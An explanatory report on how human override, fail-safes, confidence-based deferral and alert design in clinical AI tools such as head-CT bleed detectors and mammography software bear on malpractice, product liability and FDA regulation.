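# Human override and fail-safe design in clinical AI, and their effect on manufacturer liability

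## Clinical decision support, human override and the basics of liability

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. It might warn of a drug interaction, propose a diagnosis or mark a scan as urgent. The clinician then decides what to do. Manufacturers usually sell these systems as advice that the clinician can reject. Many also build in functions that stop the system, or hand the case to a person, when its output is too uncertain. If a patient is harmed anyway, someone may have to pay compensation, and the manufacturer can point out that a qualified human made the final decision. Lawyers disagree about how far this argument protects the manufacturer from liability.

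### Advice and action

Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, describes decision support systems as supporting clinical decisions without dictating or executing them. The software affects the patient only through the clinician. In Prictor's hypothetical, an engineer misunderstands how a drug database sorts its entries, so a prescribing system recommends a beta blocker for a heart-attack patient who already takes a drug with the same effect. The patient dies of an overdose. The recommendation takes effect only because a clinician writes the prescription, and the clinician could have checked the medication record first.

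An autonomous system acts without waiting for a clinician's approval. If a pump changes a drug dose from sensor readings, for example, the patient has already received the dose by the time a clinician looks at the record. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests that the developer should be liable for an autonomous tool that clinicians use correctly, and the clinician for an assistive one. This division may be too simple, because assistive tools differ a great deal in how much room they leave the clinician to disagree.

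Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some decision support is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that its maker intends it to inform a clinician's judgment and not to "replace or direct" it. Software that analyses a medical image never qualifies for this exemption, so an AI that reads CT scans is a regulated device even though it is also decision support in the ordinary sense.

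### The head-scan example

A patient with a head injury comes to an emergency department and has a CT scan. An AI checks the scan for bleeding inside the skull and passes its result to a radiologist, who can accept or override it. In the "missed bleed" scenario, the AI wrongly reports no bleeding and the radiologist accepts the result. In the "wrong override" scenario, the AI correctly flags a bleed but the radiologist dismisses the flag. In both scenarios, the patient goes home untreated and suffers permanent brain damage.

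Similar tools are on the market. The FDA (2023) cleared Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, which moves scans with suspected bleeding up the radiologist's worklist, and Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported the clearance of another such product. The Annalise software does less than the AI in the example, since it does not point to a place in the image and its indications for use exclude standalone clinical decisions and ruling out a bleed.

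Its test results still suggest how each version could come about. On thin-slice scans, at the one cutoff tested, the software caught 93.1% of bleeds within the brain tissue and did not flag 85.6% of the scans without one. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans and 100 of them contain such a bleed. At those rates, the software flags 93 of the bleeds, misses 7, and also flags about 130 of the 900 scans that have no bleed. The radiologist therefore sees some 223 flags, more than half of them false, and 777 unflagged scans, of which 7 contain a bleed. With fewer bleeds, even more of the flags would be false. A radiologist who uses such software daily will learn to doubt its flags and to trust that unflagged scans are clear. Both habits are reasonable on average, and each produces one version of the example.

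Raising the cutoff score above which the software flags a scan reduces false alarms but causes more missed bleeds, so whoever sets the cutoff decides in advance which error will be more common. For bleeding between the skull and the brain, again on thin-slice scans, a higher cutoff raised the share of bleed-free scans left unflagged from 86.7% to 96.9% but lowered the share of bleeds caught from 91.4% to 86.5%.

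### Override and fail-safe

A clinician overrides a system by rejecting, changing or stopping its output or action. An override is meaningful if the person making it has the information, time, competence and authority to do so, and if it takes effect in the system. A radiologist who has a long queue and sees only the words "no bleed" can override the result by clicking a button, but has little information or time to decide when to click it.

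A fail-safe puts a system into a less harmful state when it fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. For example, an AI built for adult scans might reject a child's scan. Deferral is a similar protection in which the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person because its confidence is low. As a simpler safeguard, the Annalise software never lowers a scan's existing priority, so if it misses a bleed, the scan keeps the priority it would have had without the AI.

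An override works only if a person notices that something is wrong. A fail-safe can work with nobody watching, but it needs something to trigger it. If the AI in the missed bleed is confident and the scan looks like the ones it was trained on, it will not defer, and the radiologist's own reading is the only protection.

### What the patient must prove

The injured patient has up to three kinds of claim, and can often bring more than one of them at once.

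Medical malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient sues the clinician, and often the hospital that employs them, and must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A treating clinician plainly owes the duty, so the argument is usually about breach and causation. Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A wrong choice is not by itself a breach, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes the English rule as imposing liability for failing to make a reasonable choice.

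US courts traditionally based the standard of care on custom, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes Restatements that summarise and try to improve American common law. Nikolic (2026) explains in *Regarded as Competent* that its new malpractice Restatement defines the standard as care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" and treats custom only as evidence of it. Restatements do not bind courts, and Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expected many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The choice of test could decide the case of the missed bleed. If most radiologists came to only glance at scans that the AI had reported clean, custom would tend to excuse a radiologist who did the same. Under the newer test, the patient could still win by showing that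 radiologists themselves regard the habit as substandard.

The patient must also prove causation by showing that a competent reading would have led to treatment and that the treatment would have helped. If the bleed was already untreatable when the patient arrived, the claim fails however careless the radiologist was. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, American juries commonly decide such claims by choosing between experts whom the two sides have hired, while German judges rely on court-appointed experts.

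Ordinary negligence has the same structure, but the standard is the care of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. It also covers conduct outside clinical care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that fails to vet an AI system or install its updates, and a developer that fails to validate its model on suitable data. The duty of care can be hard to establish against a manufacturer. Prictor points out that a patient suing a software developer must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care, which the patient does not have to argue when suing a doctor. Even if the patient sues only the clinician, the clinician may bring the developer into the case as a second defendant.

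Product liability concerns the product rather than conduct. The patient sues the manufacturer, or another business in the chain of sale, and must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Most states have adopted the American Law Institute's 1965 rule, reproduced in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, under which a seller can be liable despite having "exercised all possible care". It is less certain whether the rule applies to software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found US courts reluctant to apply product liability to something intangible. The Product Liability Directive that the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament adopted in 2024 does cover software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according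 to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American law sorts product defects into three kinds, following a Restatement of 1998.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Such defects are rare in software, but one hospital's installation might contain a corrupted copy of the model that misses bleeds every other copy catches.

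A design defect is a fault in how the manufacturer conceived the product, so every copy has it. Under the 1998 definition, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Possible alternatives in the head-scan example include a lower cutoff, a deferral function for poor-quality images, or a screen that shows the radiologist why the AI reached its result. Because the test depends on what is reasonable, it is in practice closer to negligence than the 1965 language suggests.

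A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. In the Annalise tests, for example, the software caught 91.4% of bleeds between skull and brain on thin-slice scans but only 82.4% on thicker ones at the same cutoff. The company disclosed the drop in its FDA submission. A manufacturer that knew of such a drop and did not disclose it would risk a warning claim from a patient whose hospital used thick slices. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, the manufacturer generally owes this warning to the clinician, not the patient.

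An error by the AI does not prove any of these defects. A tool that catches 93% of bleeds will miss 7 in 100 even when it works as its makers intended, and Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle when they can show that software failed but cannot identify the specific flaw behind the failure. The directive is easier on claimants. It has no three-part scheme, and a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". The patient still has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court must presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that what is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

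The patient has a harder case under either system when the radiologist wrongly overrides the AI, because the AI's answer was right. The patient would have to argue that the design led the radiologist to dismiss that answer, perhaps by producing too many false alarms alongside the true ones. Prictor doubts that such claims would succeed when software works as intended but its alerts wear clinicians down, mainly because causation would be hard to prove.

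### What "reducing manufacturer liability" can mean

People who say that human override reduces a manufacturer's liability may mean any of three things, and the differences matter to the patient and the other parties to the case. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million.

The strongest meaning is that the patient has no claim against the manufacturer. A court might find that the manufacturer owed no duty, that the product had no defect, or that the radiologist's decision was the only legal cause of the harm. A rule of law may also block the claim. US preemption doctrine bars state-court injury claims over certain devices that the FDA has reviewed, and the directive exempts a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The patient must then seek compensation from the radiologist or the hospital. If the radiologist also acted reasonably,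 which is quite possible in the missed bleed, the patient may recover nothing.

A weaker meaning is that the manufacturer bears a smaller share of the loss. Apportionment divides a loss among the parties who contributed to it. For a $1 million loss, a jury might put 70% of the blame on the radiologist and 30% on the manufacturer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer owes $300,000. In a state with joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from either defendant and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The directive goes further in the patient's favour, because the manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the AI was defective, a radiologist's careless acceptance of its result does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient,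 although the patient's own fault can.

It can also mean that the manufacturer pays the patient and recovers the money from someone else. Sometimes the law gives it the right to do this, as when one defendant has paid more than its share. Often the right comes from an indemnity clause, a contract term by which one party agrees to cover the other's losses from claims. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the manufacturer in full, the manufacturer pays the $1 million and then bills the hospital for it. A manufacturer can also indemnify a hospital. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain for terms under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for misuse or poor deployment. Under the directive, no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured patient, so an indemnity clause only moves the loss between businesses. If the hospital is insolvent,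 the manufacturer may never recover the $1 million.

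## How override and fail-safe functions are built

An override works only if somebody notices the error, so device engineers prefer safety measures that do not depend on anyone noticing. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, sets an order of priority for manufacturers based on that preference.

### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 covers software as well as physical devices, according to its publisher, ISO (2019). *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from BSI, the British standards body, explains the order in which a manufacturer applies risk controls. The manufacturer first tries to design out the danger, for example by making a single-use device impossible to reuse. If it cannot do that, it adds protective measures such as barriers, shields and alarms. If the risk is still too high, it gives users information, including warnings, instructions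 and training. It must then estimate the remaining risk and check that the measures have not created new risks. A manufacturer that cannot bring the risk down, and cannot show that the benefits outweigh it, has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

The Annalise software's rule against lowering a scan's priority is an example of safe design. An automatic stop that rejects a child's scan and an alarm on the radiologist's screen are both protective measures. A sentence in the manual about poor results on thick slices is information for the user.

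An override button is harder to place in the order of risk controls because it is part of the product, like a protective measure, but depends on a person, like a warning. The stop button beside a factory machine works well because the operator can see a sleeve caught in the rollers. A radiologist who reads the words "no bleed" sees no comparable sign that something is wrong. In practice, the button's usefulness depends on the information that comes with it, so it ranks lower in the order than it appears to.

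The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes hardware safeguards. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that physically prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. One software error appeared only when an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly. The Therac-20 contained the same kind of error, but its interlocks shut the machine down and nobody was hurt. In one Therac-25 accident, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave the operator a chance to intervene. But operators saw such messages often and could not tell from the number what was wrong.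 The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

### Advice and alerts

In the simplest design, the software shows a recommendation and nothing happens until a clinician accepts, changes or rejects it. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (Rose, Clemens and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for choosing drugs. A language model proposes a change to the patient's medication, and fixed rules check the dose, contraindications and interactions. The screen links to the evidence behind the proposal. If the patient's data are incomplete, the system displays its uncertainty and prompts the clinician to verify the proposal before using it. The paper presents only a design, which has not yet been tested in a trial.

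An override's effectiveness depends heavily on how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), includes a "pre-worded patient report" among the possible outputs of a head-CT system. A radiologist can accept such a report by signing it but has to rewrite it to reject it, so accepting is much quicker even though both options are on the screen.

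An interrupting alert shows the recommendation in a window that the clinician must dismiss before continuing, sometimes by giving a reason. A blocking alert stops the order until the clinician changes it or obtains permission. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared the two in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert warned against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the near-blocking alerts and 14% of the ordinary warnings, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

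A blocking alert protects the patient from a careless clinician, but it can also prevent correct treatment when the software is wrong. An interrupting alert lets the clinician overrule mistaken software, but a careless clinician can also dismiss a correct warning, and every false alarm makes clinicians more likely to ignore the alert. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for new risks like these after adding a control.

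### Reading before or after the AI

A designer also has to decide when the clinician sees the AI's answer. In breast screening, two radiologists commonly read every mammogram. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes three ways to use AI in this process. The AI can act as an independent second reader, sort the exams before anyone reads them, or mark the images while the radiologists read.

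Vara MG, a product that German screening centres use, shows its assessment before the radiologist reads some exams and after the reading for others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software to read the exam. The software tags exams that look clearly healthy as "normal" in the worklist, where the radiologist sees the tag before opening the images. For exams that look highly suspicious, it shows nothing until the radiologist has read them. If the radiologist calls such an exam clear, a function the company calls the safety net shows an alert that marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

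The safety net alert appeared in 2,233 exams. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 and rejected it in 1,156. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group. Screening records alone cannot show how many rejections were mistakes, because women who are not recalled have no further tests.

The "normal" tag works the other way round, and it resembles the missed bleed. The software tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Radiologists disagreed and recalled 1,905 of these women, and found 20 cancers. That is about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged exams, so radiologists who stay alert will rarely find one. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety net alert. Tagged exams are probably easier to read, so the tag may not explain the whole difference.

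After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the software than without it. Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the software, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the safety net from that of the tag.

A manufacturer could build the same safety net for head scans. The radiologist would record a reading, and the AI's result would appear only if the two disagreed. In the case of the missed bleed, the radiologist would have examined the scan without first seeing "no bleed". A radiologist must still read every scan in full, so the hospital gains accuracy but saves little time. A hospital that buys the AI to shorten its queue may not want this design.

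### Confidence scores and unfamiliar scans

A result of "no bleed" doesn't show whether the AI's calculation was close to the decision cutoff, but many systems can also produce a confidence score. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype that computes a confidence score for each head scan. The score combines the result's distance from the cutoff with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty, and it ranges from 50% to 100%.

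A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that results scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Neural networks tend to give scores that are too high. Calibration can also be good on average but poor for a rare condition, because common cases dominate the average. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which this hidden miscalibration made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions. A head-scan AI could thus have reliable scores overall but still give high scores to wrong results for an unusual type of bleed.

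A hospital can also estimate confidence in a commercial AI's answers without access to its code. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared AI. If all five agreed with it, the radiologist could trust the result more, and if few or none did, the radiologist would set the result aside and read the scan as usual. The method does require labelled scans to train the models, and the team used 18,370.

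All five models agreed with the commercial AI on 1,617 of the 2,919 test scans. All six were wrong on 138 of those, or about one in twelve, mostly because the bleed was extremely subtle or because something else closely resembled one. The test set had many more bleeds than an ordinary hospital sees. When models tend to make errors on the same scans, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

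The value of a doubt signal also varies with the setting. Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists corrected the errors among "no bleed" results flagged as doubtful. The relative gain in accuracy was 3.4% when 30% of scans contained a bleed, but only 0.41% when 5% did. The false-alarm rates were 1.1% and 1.4%, respectively. The same function could therefore be useful in an emergency department but a nuisance in an outpatient clinic.

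The safeguards above do not properly handle scans unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on scans of adult heads will still produce a result for a child's head, and may give it a high score. Designers therefore add separate checks. The software can read the file's labels and reject a scan with the wrong age, body part or scanner setting. It can also convert the image into a list of numerical features, measure how far they lie from those of the training scans, and reject the image if the distance exceeds a set limit. Lowering that limit stops more unfamiliar scans but also rejects many that the AI would have read correctly.

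A manufacturer could use the same kind of check for the thick-slice problem in the Annalise tests. Besides disclosing the problem, it could have the software read the slice thickness from the file and decline thick-slice scans. An injured patient's expert would probably propose this as an alternative design. But a hospital that produces only thick slices would then get no help from the software, even though it still caught most of the bleeds on those scans.

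### Deferral

In the basic version of deferral, the AI hands over every case whose confidence score falls below a set threshold.

In an invented example, a hospital's AI reads 1,000 head scans and misses 10 of the 100 that show a bleed. The hospital then sets the threshold so that the AI defers the 150 scans with the lowest confidence, which include 7 of the 10 misses. A radiologist reads those 7 without having seen a false "no bleed". The other 3 misses are among the 850 scans the AI still answers.

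Moving the threshold changes both the workload and the number of misses left. The table continues the invented example.

| Scans deferred | Misses sent to a full human read | Misses left with the AI's answer | Extra full reads for each further miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 150 | 7 | 3 | 33 |
| 300 | 9 | 1 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 700 |

If a full read takes two minutes longer than checking the AI's answer, deferring 150 scans adds five hours of reading and deferring 300 adds ten. The additional 150 scans include only two more bleeds that the AI would miss. A radiologist may also overlook some of the bleeds in deferred scans, so the table shows the most that deferral could achieve.

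The misses that remain after deferral are the ones the AI was most confident about. At the 150-scan setting, a radiologist checking the remaining answers sees a wrong "no bleed" about once in 280 scans. Because deferral makes the AI's answers more reliable, the radiologist has more reason to trust them, including the few that are wrong.

The real figures from the Siemens prototype are less favourable than the invented ones. Tombach and colleagues ran it on 2,960 scans from one German hospital, 314 of them with a bleed, and it missed about 20. Treating every result below 60% confidence as suspicious sent 73 more scans for review and reduced the misses to 16. The extra work was small, but most of the missed bleeds had scores above the threshold. The researchers also chose the 60% threshold using the same scans they used to measure its benefit, and all the scans came from one model of scanner.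 They say other hospitals would need to reassess the threshold.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a mammography study in which deferral did better. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used 41,469 past exams, setting their thresholds on half and testing on the rest. The AI decided the 38% of exams for which its predictions were classed as certain, and two radiologists read the others. The strategy would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI would have cleared, with high certainty, one exam showing a cancer that the original screening had caught, although one of the two original radiologists had also called that exam clear.

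In that design, no radiologist looks at the 38%. A manufacturer could argue that a human was responsible for the deferred exams, but no human made a decision on the others. Deferral can therefore strengthen the override argument in some cases and remove it in others, within the same product.

A system can also divide the work by the AI's answer instead of its confidence. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a 2025 study, simulated this approach in liver-cancer screening. Radiologists rechecked the images that one model had called free of lesions and those that another model would not have recalled, cases in which a miss would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This cut their workload by 54.5% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity.

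A fixed threshold also doesn't account for whether the human would do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces a more ambitious method, learning to defer, to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The system learns where the AI and the human each make mistakes. It defers when the expected loss from the AI's errors exceeds the expected loss from the human's errors plus a penalty for using the human's time. For example, if the AI errs on 8% of a certain type of scan, a radiologist errs on 3%, and the hospital counts the radiologist's time as equivalent to another 2% in errors, the system defers because 8% is more than the combined 5%. If the radiologist also errs on 8%, the system doesn't defer, no matter how low the AI's confidence is.

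*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The ordinary version, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred. The best single approach, showing radiologists the suggestion every time, reached 92.3%.

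The gain is large, but it comes from a small dataset. The team had to pool up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the system never learned the strengths of individual radiologists. It reached its top score knowing only which disease was in question, and adding the image did not improve that score. It had therefore mostly learned which kind of reader to use for each disease, and a hospital could write much of that down as a rule.

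According to *OmniMed-Jev*, two 2026 studies, by Cocchieri and colleagues and Machcha and colleagues, show that medical models rarely abstain when it matters clinically. A deferral function in the product's specification is therefore little evidence of safety until someone has measured which errors it catches.

### Closed-loop devices, shutdown and logs

A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment in response. In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor reads glucose, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump changes the background dose, often while the patient is asleep. The patient still enters meals and confirms the larger doses that go with them. According to Gaube and colleagues, the patient has real power to override the system, since they can reject a suggested dose or suspend the automation at any time.

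Deciding what a device should do when it detects a fault is difficult. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) makes recommendations on the design, testing and labelling of these devices. A summary by the consultancy RegDesk describes fallback mode as the state a device enters when a detected fault stops its normal operation. An insulin pump cannot safely stay off for long, because a patient without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If the pump keeps dosing from a broken sensor's readings, the patient's glucose could fall severely. Designers therefore commonly have the pump return to a preset background rate and sound an alarm so that the patient can take over.

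Fallback depends on the device detecting the fault. A lost wireless signal is easy to detect. Gaube and colleagues mention a harder case, the "compression low", where the patient lies on the sensor and it reports a false drop in glucose. The reading arrives normally and looks plausible, so it does not trigger the fallback, and the pump may withhold insulin that the patient needs.

Shutdown works on a larger scale. In Gaube and colleagues' head-CT example, a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected uses, tell the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the manufacturer. The hospital can do without the AI for a while because radiologists can still read the scans. That is harder if the hospital has cut staff to match the AI's output. Air traffic control, another of their examples, keeps basic backup systems that can do just enough to land every aircraft safely.

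Logs can help people decide when to use that power. Rose and colleagues propose recording every override and modification, along with errors and adverse events. A radiologist learns little from dismissing one flag, but a department that sees forty dismissed flags from the same scanner has found a fault worth reporting. To be useful after an injury, a head-scan log would need to include the software version, the cutoff in use, the result and score, what the radiologist's screen displayed, and the radiologist's response. If any of these are missing, the parties may be unable to establish whether the radiologist ignored a warning or never received one.

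### What makes an override meaningful

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would still help. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They tried out the framework by filling in templates for four fields, including head CT and insulin delivery. It is a reasoned checklist, and no one has yet measured whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients.

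Of the conditions an override depends on, time is probably the easiest to lose. A radiologist may have full authority to reject the AI's result but a target that leaves only seconds to consider each scan. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The manufacturer doesn't set the hospital's targets, but it may advertise a time saving that radiologists can achieve only by glancing at each "no bleed" result, without looking for the AI's mistakes.

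A clinician who has time to check an output may still lack access to the inputs behind it. An early version of the Siemens software returned a single image for each scan, marked "suspected bleeding" if it had found something and "processing completed" if it had not. The second message gave the radiologist nothing to examine, but the radiologist could still read the scan. A doctor who receives only a risk score, computed from records they cannot open, has no independent way to tell whether the score is wrong.

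Sometimes nobody with the authority or competence to override a system is present. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis software for places with few radiologists, including Tanzania. The software can run without a trained reader on site. Patients may be sent for more tests or sent home based on its output, and they have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement in such systems. Clinics use the software because they lack trained readers, so meeting this requirement would mean finding some, perhaps by sending doubtful images to a distant hospital.

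An override may take effect too late. A patient who wakes to an alarm can suspend the insulin pump, but the insulin already in the body keeps working. Low glucose can also impair thinking and cause seizures or unconsciousness, which can leave the patient unable to suspend the pump.

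## What regulators require of human review

A clinician's ability to check and reject an AI's output has legal consequences even before anyone is injured. In the United States, it can take software out of medical device regulation. In the European Union, it will be a design requirement for most diagnostic AI, although legislators have postponed this to 2028.

### The US exemption for advice a clinician can check

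The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. In its January guidance, the FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the four criteria that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
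3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion rules out the head-scan AI, so the exemption matters mainly for tools that work from the written record, such as those that suggest drugs or estimate a patient's risk.

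All four criteria concern what the manufacturer intends. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test with users whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. But the statute doesn't require proof that clinicians do so, so a tool can qualify even if they never open the explanation.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers seeking to meet the independent-review criterion state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the data the software needs and describe in plain language how the developers built the algorithm, what data they relied on and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected, such as an absent test result. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests first showing them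 the information most relevant to the decision. A manufacturer may use another approach if it achieves the same purpose.

One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this can be. A tool reads a patient's record, including the written mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up, a decision that isn't urgent. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still regulate the tool as a device, because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up and independence of the training and test data, or the main variables behind each recommendation. For a neural network, the variables could be the hardest of these to disclose, since its developers may not know what drove a particular answer. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products can meet the criteria.

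### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt. A tool that recommended a single drug counted as a device even if only one drug made sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

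Covington notes that the FDA has changed its enforcement policy but not its reading of the statute, so a tool that gives a single recommendation remains a device in the agency's view, and a later administration could resume enforcement. The guidance also leaves "clinically appropriate" undefined. A list makes the clinician choose, whereas a clinician can accept a single recommendation with one click, though a list padded with unsuitable drugs would not have protected patients much either.

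The FDA also changed its reasoning about software for time-critical decisions, though the practical result is much the same. It used to hold that such software did not count as giving recommendations. It now places the software outside the exemption because a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can avoid regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA would also regulate software that uses the radiologist's report of a suspected stroke patient's head CT, rather than the scan itself, to indicate whether to start a drug. Covington notes that the guidance still does not define when a decision becomes time-critical.

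The FDA believes that urgency makes clinicians more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led them to reject it. This bias can cause a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

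The older evidence for the FDA's concern about automation bias is thin, but there is newer medical evidence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This supports the FDA's general concern, but not its specific claim that time pressure makes the bias worse.

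### The incentive to design around review

If a tool that recommends antibiotics from a patient's record shows only the name of a drug, or is used for patients whose treatment cannot wait, the FDA can regulate it as a device. The manufacturer may then have to submit evidence before selling it, run a regulated quality system and report injuries. The manufacturer can sell the tool without FDA review if the tool shows the guideline it applied, the results it used and the results it lacked, and the clinician has time to consider them.

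This incentive may benefit patients, because a doctor who can see that the tool had no kidney test result is more likely to reject a dangerous dose. But the company decides for itself whether its product qualifies for the exemption, and the FDA does not examine exempt software before sale. The company also qualifies by giving clinicians the means to review the software's recommendations, and gains nothing extra by measuring how many errors they catch.

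The exemption may discourage some protective features because it excludes software that "directs" a clinician's judgment, and a manufacturer might worry that a blocking alert would count as directing it. The FDA lists ordinary drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt functions, although in the warfarin trial they stopped far fewer orders than the near-blocking alert did.

### When federal review blocks a lawsuit

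Federal regulation can also protect a manufacturer from injury claims. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. This preemption can cover court judgments as well as state regulations, because a finding of defective design implies that the manufacturer should have designed the device differently. The strength of the protection depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

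Premarket approval is the FDA's most demanding route and applies to the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and afterwards needs permission for design changes that affect safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery after the doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The US Supreme Court held that premarket approval barred the patient's claims, including one for defective design. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. For example, a patient could sue a company that sold a version of the device different from the one the FDA had approved.

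Most AI devices instead reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that had failed. The Supreme Court let the claims proceed, largely because the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker for equivalence and had not required any particular design. Manufacturers of cleared devices can still have some protection, since a federal rule for a specific type of device may displace a conflicting state requirement.

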